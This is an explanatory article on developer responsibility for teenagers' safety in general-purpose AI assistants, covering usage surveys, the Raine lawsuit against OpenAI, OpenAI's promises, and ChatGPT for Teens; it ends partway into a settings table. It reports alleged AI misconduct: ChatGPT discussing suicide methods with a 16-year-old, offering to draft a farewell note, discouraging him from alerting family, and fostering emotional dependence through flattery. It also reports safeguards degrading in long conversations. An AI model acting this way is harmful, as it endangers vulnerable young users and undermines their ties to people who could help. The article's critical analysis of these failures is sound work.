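# Developer responsibility for child safety in general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT

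## Teenagers, general-purpose assistants and the developer's part in their safety

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot meant for any task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok, rather than one sold as a companion or tutor. The companies did not build these products for children, but very large numbers of children use them. Developer responsibility for child safety is the share of the work of protecting these children that falls to the company that trains and runs the assistant, rather than to parents, schools or lawmakers. How large that share should be became a pressing question for OpenAI after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued the company in August 2025.

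### How many young people use them, and for what

In March 2026 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of these children, 67% had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. When asked which AI they used most often, 40% of the whole sample named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product.

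Common Sense Media is an advocacy group that also rates these products, but the nonpartisan Pew Research Center got a similar result. Its *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 pairs of teenagers and parents in autumn 2025 and found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure for Britain, where 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI of some kind.

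Most of this use is mundane. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure is a good argument for access but weak evidence about safety, because it includes teenagers who ask about algebra on Monday and self-harm on Thursday.

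Emotional use is harder to measure. Pew found that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for "emotional support or advice". Common Sense Media found that 37% of young AI users discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or roughly a third of all the children in its sample. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the highest figure. In the survey of 5,500 students it describes, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. The Jed Foundation, the suicide-prevention charity that ran the survey, drew the students from 21 schools and districts enrolled in its own programmes, so they do not represent the country. Wording and sampling probably explain most of the difference between these figures, and Pew's 12% looks like a minimum.

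### Minimum ages

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set a minimum age of 13, or higher where national law requires it, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. A version of xAI's *Terms of Service* from earlier in 2026 had the same two rules and also required the parent to agree to the terms. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude.

To use Gemini, a person must be at least 13 with a personal or school account and at least 18 with a work account, according to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*. Google raises the minimum in some countries, to 14 in Austria and South Korea and 16 in Bulgaria and Croatia. A younger child can use Gemini only after a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's parental-control app, and not at all in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

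Many children use chatbots despite these limits. A second national survey, summarised in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Some of that use is legitimate, since Google offers supervised access to under-13s. ChatGPT's terms allow no such access, but its sign-up process does little to enforce them. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, tests AI products for risks to children. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT asked new users for their age, but never asked the institute's testers to prove it and did not verify a parent's permission. A child can also use ChatGPT, and parts of Gemini, without signing in.

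### Why an assistant for everyone is a different problem

The maker of a children's product knows roughly who the user is and can review the material before a child sees it. A general-purpose assistant composes each reply when the user asks, and the same model answers a lawyer and a 13-year-old. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, adds settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages by their content) and interface features to the ordinary product. For these to work, OpenAI has to apply them to the right accounts, and the model, which teenagers still share with adults, has to respond as they require.

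Applying teen protections to the right accounts requires age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. In the simplest form, the user enters a birth date. Age prediction uses a model to estimate from account and usage signals whether someone is under 18. Age verification requires proof, through an identity document or a facial check. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (J, 2025), Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, pointed out that ChatGPT lacks the natural checkpoints of other platforms, such as a credit card check. Prediction therefore becomes the first safeguard instead of a backup, and somebody has to decide how often it may misclassify a 13-year-old as an adult.

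Teenagers' conversations with these assistants are also open-ended. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test on moles and conversions, he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. There is no boundary between the homework question and the anxious one, and a list of banned topics would catch neither. J argues that a chatbot can mishandle a disclosure or reinforce a dependency without producing a sentence that a moderator would remove.

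An assistant's memory and human-like manner increase the risks to teenagers. The teenage accounts that the institute opened had memory on by default, which lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation into later ones. Google warns parents that Gemini "can feel like a human" and is not "a person to confide in". J counts constant availability, persistent memory and unfailing agreeableness as product choices, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) likewise treats the human-like manner as something designers can adjust. The Child Mind Institute goes further and attributes the assistants' charm to a wish to hold users' attention and mine their data. The case for developer responsibility holds whatever the motive, because the company sets the assistant's manner and could set it differently.

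Adolescents may be more exposed to these risks than adults. *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (ASU News, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that adolescents learn how to handle relationships through emotionally charged dealings with friends, partners and family. An assistant that never tires or takes offence gives them little practice in this.

### The kinds of harm

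Six kinds of harm recur in the tests, lawsuits and statutes on the subject:

- Missed crises: a teenager reveals suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, and the assistant gives no crisis referral, meaning a reply that directs a user in danger to a hotline, a professional or another source of help.
- Harmful content: the assistant supplies material unfit for the user's age, which 17% of young chatbot users told Common Sense Media had happened to them at least once.
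- Emotional dependence: the user comes to lean on the assistant in place of people, a risk that shows in the quarter of those discussing their feelings with AI who sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do.
- Sexual exploitation: offenders use AI to make sexual images of children or to groom them, or the assistant itself takes part in sexual roleplay with a minor.
- Loss of learning: the assistant does the work that was supposed to teach the student something, and one in ten American teenagers told Pew that they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.
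- Misuse of data: a company puts intimate conversations to uses the child never considered, such as training new models, which OpenAI does by default with teenagers' chats.

Researchers do not yet know how much of the distress seen among young chatbot users is caused by the chatbots. In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Both results could arise because unhappy children seek out chatbots. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, told NPR that she cannot tell from her data whether chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to chatbot use. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina,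 thinks, based on preliminary evidence, that both may be true.

Developers have a duty to teenagers in a crisis whether or not the assistant caused their distress. If teenagers are already distressed when they come to the assistant, the quality of its reply matters even more. In a national survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and that 69% of those had used tools made for some other purpose. In *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, the foundation's chief medical officer said that young people often stop at such tools instead of being led to human help.

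### Who controls what

Parents can talk to their children, take away a device, and link their account to a teenager's where the product allows it. Schools can set rules for assignments and decide whether to enable an assistant on school accounts. In Common Sense Media's survey, 73% of children said their school had told them what they may use AI for in schoolwork, but only 56% said it had talked to them about using AI safely. The state can impose duties, demand records and punish breaches, usually some time after the event.

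Only the developer can change how the model replies. The developer also decides when a product is ready to release, chooses the default settings, sorts accounts by age, decides what triggers an alert to a parent, and holds the logs needed to measure how often these safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells companies that build its models into their own products to add safeguards when they serve minors, and makes them "solely responsible" for lawful use. By that reasoning, OpenAI has the same duty for ChatGPT, because it provides that product to minors directly.

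Families have little they can enforce under contract. In its US terms, OpenAI offers the service "as is" and, where the law allows, caps its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* at least commit it to "reasonable skill and care".

### Parents or defaults

One view is that parents should decide, because they know the child and families want different things. Pew found that 18% of parents would accept their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot and 58% would not. Among households earning under $30,000, 30% would accept it. Any single rule set by a company will therefore override some parents' considered judgement. Google's arrangement for under-13s follows this view closely, since the child gets no access until a parent acts.

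The other view is that default settings determine how well most teenagers are protected, whatever the terms of use say about parental permission. Parents cannot supervise chatbot use they do not know about. In the Pew survey, only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 28% were unsure and 42% had never discussed the subject. Children do not reliably report problems either. Of those who told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had shown them something unsuitable, a third had told a trusted adult. ChatGPT's parental controls work only on a linked account, and a teenager can unlink it at any time. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* argues that parents cannot manage these tools alone because "it's not a fair fight".

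In the Jed Foundation's national survey, young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used generative AI for their mental health. This may be the most important reason not to rely on parents, because parental controls are least likely to reach some of the teenagers who most need protection.

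This evidence favors the argument from defaults, at least for emergencies. Parents can still adjust a sound default to suit their child. But some defaults are bad. J warns that a lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal may look for comfort somewhere riskier. So it matters exactly what a company has promised to build into its defaults, and whether anyone can check that it has done so.

### Four levels of commitment

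Outsiders can hold a firm to its word at four levels, each more demanding than the one before.

1. A stated priority is what the company says it puts first. OpenAI's post of July 2026 lists four commitments, beginning with teen safety "even when it may conflict with other goals". Outsiders rarely see those conflicts, so they can hardly ever show that the company broke such a promise.
2. A written rule lays down how the product should behave. OpenAI's main example is the Model Spec, its public document on model behaviour, which has a section on users under 18. A reader can compare any given reply with the rule.
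3. A product feature is something the company has shipped, such as an alert to parents or a setting that limits sensitive content. Anyone with an account can find out whether it exists.
4. A measured result is how often the protection does its job, on cases that resemble real ones and by a standard fixed in advance.

OpenAI has a commitment, a rule and a product feature for directing teenagers in crisis to help, but ChatGPT still fell short when tested. One of the company's four commitments is "We encourage real-world support in times of need". The Model Spec makes this a rule by requiring ChatGPT to steer young users towards family, friends and local professionals, and ChatGPT for Teens is meant to apply that rule. After the feature launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried 201 prompts that three child and adolescent psychiatrists had already judged to warrant a crisis resource. On accounts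 registered to 13-year-olds, 74% of the replies named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource, down from 77% before the launch. The institute's pass mark is 95%, applied to each severe harm separately.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the small fall is weak evidence about the effect of the teenage settings. The 74% figure does not rely on that comparison, but it does depend on what counts as a referral. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and a company free to choose its measure after the test could report that figure instead.

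## The death of Adam Raine and OpenAI's promises of September 2025

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Over the next five weeks, OpenAI admitted a weakness in its safeguards and promised new protections for teenagers.

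### What the family alleges

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, wrote in autumn 2025, gives the fullest account of the family's case. Its contents are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central ones.

According to the lawyers, Adam began asking ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about anxiety and a lack of feeling. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but did not suggest a mental-health professional. In later conversations it told him that it knew him better than his brother did, discussed methods of suicide, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find, and offered to draft a farewell note. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it.

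The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's own data contained warning signs. The company's moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm, and the lawyers count 377 flagged messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16. Yet the company's systems never stopped a conversation. If these counts are right, OpenAI had a signal but no rule for acting on it. However, the software scored the last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk, so a rule applied to each message separately would have missed the most urgent one. The lawyers also don't say how many harmless conversations the same thresholds would flag.

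The family blames design choices in GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Memory was on by default, the model wrote with human-like warmth and flattery, and it kept offering to continue the conversation.

Raine's parents also object to a change in OpenAI's written rules. Guidelines from 2022 instructed the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The first Model Spec, published five days before GPT-4o, instructed it to let people in distress feel heard, to give them crisis resources where applicable, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

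The family reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the words they quote are narrower, since a boy who says he is thinking of suicide is not promoting it. The refusal those guidelines suggested, "I can't answer that", also did not refer users to help, whereas the clinicians whose open letter the family cites wanted ChatGPT to point users to a trusted person or a hotline. Under the February 2025 rules, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the alleged replies would have broken the rule in force when Adam died. The family's lawyers respond that OpenAI had made this rule unworkable by also telling the model never to leave the conversation.

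The family alleges that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. They say he overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Their lawyers rely on unnamed reports for the one-week figure, which OpenAI's internal records would confirm or refute.

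### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. According to the company, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

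OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and included an instruction not to treat the output as one's only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), he objects that OpenAI faults Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

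OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is the weakest part of its answer, at least as an account of safety. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to users who say they want to hurt themselves, so it could almost certainly foresee such messages. The argument about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is more serious because it bears directly on causation, but ChatGPT could still have made things worse for a boy who was already at risk.

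The 100 referrals are hard to assess from outside. They are evidence that ChatGPT did not only draw Adam away from help, but the number doesn't show what the other replies contained. The family's lawyers say the logs often contain no warning, even in a first exchange. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats and submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

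### Where the case stands

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raine suit with 11 others, in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused every case until a trial judge took over.

By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win under strict liability by showing that a defect caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would leave the families with claims such as negligence. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026)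 reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, so the allegations about Adam's death remain unproven.

The case has had effects beyond the lawsuit itself. California has named a child-safety law after Adam, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as coordinated but separate.

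### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, the company conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT at first gives a hotline number to a user who mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and let through content they should have blocked.

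A test made of single prompts measures the first reply in a fresh conversation, which is where OpenAI says its safeguards are most reliable. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), McBain and his co-authors asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. The chatbots regularly refused the six most dangerous questions. This result holds for opening questions, but it can't show how the same chatbots would respond to a user who had confided in them for three months.

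The Raine family's lawyers cite the system card for GPT-5 (the report of safety results that a developer publishes with a model), which OpenAI released in August 2025. They say it shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a company that looked only at the single-question score would have thought the problem was solved.

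Long conversations would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. If a model handles 99% of messages about self-harm correctly and its failures are independent, a user who sends 300 such messages will get three bad replies on average and has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one. Weakening safeguards make this worse because the failures come late in the conversation, when the user may depend on the assistant most. A pass rate per reply is therefore a poor measure of a heavy user's safety unless the developer also reports results for whole conversations.

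OpenAI has since claimed, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The significance of that figure depends on whether OpenAI counted replies or whole conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Three months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% gain for one model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on suicide and self-harm cases, but that percentage doesn't show how many unsafe replies remain.

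The Raine family calls the focus on long conversations a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. If its lawyers are right that ChatGPT sometimes failed in a first exchange, better behaviour in long conversations would fix only part of the problem, and developers would need to test both first exchanges and long conversations.

### Safety ahead of privacy and freedom

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September 2025, Altman (2025) set out three principles and acknowledged that they conflict. The first is privacy. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell a doctor or a lawyer, so he wants the law to give those conversations similar protection, with exceptions such as threats to someone's life. The second is freedom, which for adults means getting what they ask for within very broad limits. For example, an adult who wants help with a short story that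 depicts a suicide should get it.

The third principle is the protection of teenagers. Altman writes, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". His reasons are that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection. He adds that OpenAI had talked with experts and that not everyone would agree.

Adults may be given the teenage version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI will apply it when in doubt about a user's age. In some cases or countries OpenAI may also ask for identification, which Altman calls a privacy compromise worth making. With teenagers, ChatGPT is not to flirt or discuss suicide or self-harm, even in creative writing. Taken literally, the ban on discussing suicide or self-harm is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement three weeks earlier that ChatGPT answers suicidal users with empathy and a referral, since a teenager who confides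 in ChatGPT has to get some reply.

### The promises and their dates

On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls and distress alerts within a month, as part of a 120-day plan. It also said it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on the same day as Altman's ranking, added the commitments on age and emergencies. OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September and announced them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

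| Promise | Deadline given | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | End of September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Alerts to parents when a teenager is in acute distress | End of September 2025 | 29 September 2025, for linked accounts only |
| Age prediction | None at first, then "over the coming months" | Rollout began in January 2026 |
| Teenage version when age is uncertain | None | From January 2026, with age prediction |
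| Contact with authorities in an emergency | None | Procedure still in preparation on 29 September 2025 |

OpenAI met both of its firm deadlines, but some of what it delivered was narrower than it had promised. It had said that parents would be able to disable both memory and chat history, but the launch post lists a switch only for memory. The extra content protections switched on automatically only once a parent and a teenager had linked their accounts, and everyone else had to wait for age prediction.

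The alerts fall further short of what OpenAI promised. Altman had written that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts. The system it launched alerts only parents with a linked account, after a small team has reviewed what the software detected. The Raine family's lawyers overstate the problem when they write that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, but their criticism is correct for teenagers without a linked account.

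The promise about the authorities is the least settled. Altman wrote that OpenAI "will contact the authorities" if harm is imminent and it cannot reach the parents. In its other post that day, the company wrote that it "may involve law enforcement", which would let it decide not to call without breaking a promise. Two weeks later OpenAI was still "working on the right process and circumstances". The Indonesian edition of that announcement, *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), has a July 2026 note extending parental alerts to further situations, such as a ban on the teenager's account for violent activity, but it keeps the old sentence about the authorities. This is only weak evidence that the procedure was still unfinished, since companies often leave the body of an old announcement unchanged.

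One of the newer lawsuits may test that promise. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after Altman's post. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Whether that would break the promise depends on facts not yet public, including whether OpenAI had identified him as a minor and whether it could have reached a parent.

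### Does the ranking bind OpenAI to anything?

In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, Altman put safety ahead of privacy for teenagers and promised the opposite. This change of policy is the best evidence that the ranking has a practical effect. The ranking also implies that when the system misjudges age, the burden should fall on adults mistaken for teenagers. Having published the ranking, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a court that it had stayed silent about a child in danger to protect the child's privacy.

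However, the ranking contains no thresholds for how likely self-harm must be before a reviewer contacts a parent, or how unsure of a user's age OpenAI must be before it applies the teenage version. OpenAI could say it was putting safety first whether it sent reviewers every message scoring above 50% or only those above 90%. By the figures in the Raine complaint, the first rule would have produced 181 reviews of Adam's conversations and the second would have produced 23.

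OpenAI's ranking of teenagers' safety above their privacy and freedom cannot be absolute. If any gain in safety outweighed any loss of privacy, OpenAI would need to have staff read every teenager's conversations and demand identification from every user. It promised neither, and I doubt many parents would want it to. It also lets teenagers unlink their accounts from a parent's, and the parent is notified but cannot prevent it. Safety therefore carries more weight than privacy and freedom, but OpenAI has not stated how much more, so almost any decision is compatible with the ranking.

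Altman ranked the safety of teenagers above only two other interests of users, but the Raine family alleges that OpenAI put engagement and a launch date ahead of safety. A company could follow Altman's ranking in every case and still release a model after a week of testing. OpenAI's later commitment to put teen safety first even when it may conflict with "other goals" is broad enough to cover commercial aims, but it has no thresholds either.

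The second case seems stronger to me. The ranking explains why OpenAI made its promises, but only the promises are specific enough to break, and some of them barely are. To make the ranking testable, OpenAI would have to publish how unsure it must be about a user's age before the teenage version applies, and how high the risk must be before a person reviews a conversation. It would then have to let outsiders compare both thresholds with its records.

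## ChatGPT for Teens: the rules, the settings and OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI put Altman's ranking into written rules in December 2025. In August 2026, it combined its protections for teenagers in a product called ChatGPT for Teens and began publishing scores for how its models answer users under 18. Outsiders can now compare the rules with some of OpenAI's own measurements.

### Four commitments and the case for access

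OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the Under-18 Principles, the part of the Model Spec that covers users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI based them on four commitments:

- Put the safety of teenagers ahead of any other goals that may conflict with it.
- Encourage real-world support, meaning the people and trusted resources a teenager has offline.
- Treat teens like teens, without condescension but also without pretending that they are adults.
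- Be transparent about what users should expect.

OpenAI does not say what the "other goals" in the first commitment are. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, it gave three goals for its work as a whole: releasing models that empower developers and users, preventing serious harm, and keeping the company's "license to operate". A teenager's safety will probably conflict most often with empowering users, because the teenager usually wants what the rule withholds.

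The second and third commitments can also conflict. Suggesting a counsellor every time a teenager is in a bad mood encourages real-world support, but it is condescending to a 17-year-old who only wanted to complain about an exam. The commitment to transparency is fairly weak, since OpenAI can set clear expectations by publishing its rules without publishing how often ChatGPT breaks them.

OpenAI argues that teenagers should be allowed to use ChatGPT because keeping them away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared. Its July 2026 post compared this to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. This is a good argument against a total ban, but a weaker defence of ChatGPT in its present form, since teenagers could also learn to use AI through a tool limited to schoolwork. To defend the open-ended product, OpenAI would have to show that teenagers benefit from personal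 conversations with ChatGPT as well as from its help with schoolwork.

The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the principles, gave them qualified support. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people might benefit from AI if they balance it with human contact, and that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise their use. ChatGPT for Teens follows only part of that advice, because parents cannot see their children's conversations.

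OpenAI has promoted the same approach to lawmakers. In November 2025 it released the Teen Safety Blueprint, which it hoped they would use to write standards for teenagers' use of AI. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described this as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape the norms, when US senators had proposed a ban on chatbots for minors. OpenAI (2026) announced a Japanese version in March, and OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* makes a similar offer to European regulators. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies that other developers can build into their products. Lawmakers who adopt the Blueprint would be judging OpenAI by a standard it drafted itself, which is a reason to check the Blueprint against independent clinicians' recommendations.

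### The Under-18 Principles

The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers. The principles clarify how ChatGPT should apply it to them, and OpenAI lists six areas in which the model should take extra care:

- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised roleplay
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

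When a conversation moves into one of these areas, ChatGPT should apply stronger guardrails, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek trusted support offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

OpenAI's rule on suicide, which asks for extra care "when discussing" it, is looser than the ban on discussion that Altman had announced three months earlier. The later rule is better because ChatGPT can follow it when a teenager has just confided in the chatbot.

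The roleplay rule is stricter. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, ChatGPT may not take part in first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with a teenager, even if the request is fictional, historical or educational. This closes a loophole, since a user can present almost any scene as a story. But read literally, the rule also stops ChatGPT from playing Juliet for a teenage student rehearsing Romeo, although it could still explain the scene.

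A ban on roleplay does not cover ordinary conversation, where an assistant can still tell a lonely user that it missed them. OpenAI addressed this in a 2026 update to the principles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Of OpenAI's changes, this one best answers the Raine family's complaint about GPT-4o's human-like warmth.

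A reader can check a single reply for romantic language or a claim to have feelings, but emotional dependence is harder to check because it can build up over weeks of individually harmless replies. The settings also complicate the rule. Writing for the Youth AI Safety Institute, Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a teenager can make ChatGPT's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. They argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about its own nature. OpenAI believes such options make the product feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. It has not published evidence on which view is right.

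OpenAI limits the secrecy rule to secrets about unsafe behaviour, so it does not apply to a teenager who wants help planning a surprise party or who is not ready to tell the family about a boyfriend. Deciding what counts as unsafe is difficult, especially when parents and their child would disagree.

The body image protections cover extreme beauty ideals and unhealthy dieting, and the dangerous activity protections cover viral challenges and goods that minors may not buy. Adults can legally do many of these things, so the model has to withhold some answers from teenagers that it would give to adults.

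### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a plan to lose as much weight as possible in the two weeks before a party, and for ways to keep their family from noticing the skipped meals.

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says the model should balance safety, helpfulness and user autonomy when the user is an adult. The model would probably warn an adult against crash dieting and then help with a moderate plan. It might ask about the secrecy, which can be a sign of an eating disorder, but whether to tell the family is largely the adult's own decision.

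For a 15-year-old, the request falls under the rule on body image and disordered eating, and safety comes before helpfulness. ChatGPT should therefore decline to write the crash diet. It should also decline to help hide the skipped meals, because that would help the teenager keep unsafe behaviour secret. It should explain why it is declining, to be transparent.

A refusal alone would still break the other two commitments. Treating the user as a teenager means taking the worry about the party seriously, explaining without a lecture why a growing body needs regular meals, and perhaps offering meal ideas. Promoting real-world support means suggesting that the user talk to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor. If the user described a medical emergency, ChatGPT should urge them to get help immediately.

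The rules give less guidance if the teenager replies that a parent is the reason for the skipped meals. ChatGPT can suggest another adult, but the system that alerts parents cannot alert one instead.

### What every teenage account gets

OpenAI automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its age prediction estimates that they are under 18.

OpenAI's first change for these accounts is to reduce exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

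OpenAI also changes some features outside the chat for teenagers. It currently shows them no advertising, even on the free tier. In Atlas, its web browser, safe search is on by default. In Sora, its video app, endless scrolling is off by default, the app does not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, and adults cannot start private conversations with teenagers.

Health, a feature that can connect to Apple Health data and medical records, is on by default for eligible American teenagers, but they have to connect each source and give permission. The default is still an odd fit with the rest of the product, because OpenAI is inviting 13-year-olds to share some of their most sensitive data.

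Most of the August launch concerned learning. Study Mode offers guiding questions, steps and knowledge checks instead of a finished answer. A new homework reminder is supposed to detect when a teenager is trying to shortcut an assignment and redirect them to Study Mode. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from early evaluations of tools like this, but gives no figures in the launch post.

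Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated student can get around the reminder within the same chat, by switching modes or by logging out. They also found a mistake in one of OpenAI's examples, an interactive picture of the ideal gas law in which moving the sliders did not show how the variables affect one another. A student still learning the law is unlikely to notice the mistake.

The remaining features are reminders and warnings. ChatGPT regularly identifies itself as AI and warns teenagers before they upload private or sensitive images. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The break reminder does not end the session, so someone who used ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, as Adam Raine allegedly did, could dismiss it and continue.

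### Linking a parent's account

To link accounts, the parent or the teenager invites the other by email or text message, and the other person accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists no step for proving that the adult is the teenager's parent. Each teenager can link to only one adult at a time, so if the parents live apart, only one of them gets the controls and alerts.

In October 2026 the linked parent could change 11 settings:

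| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
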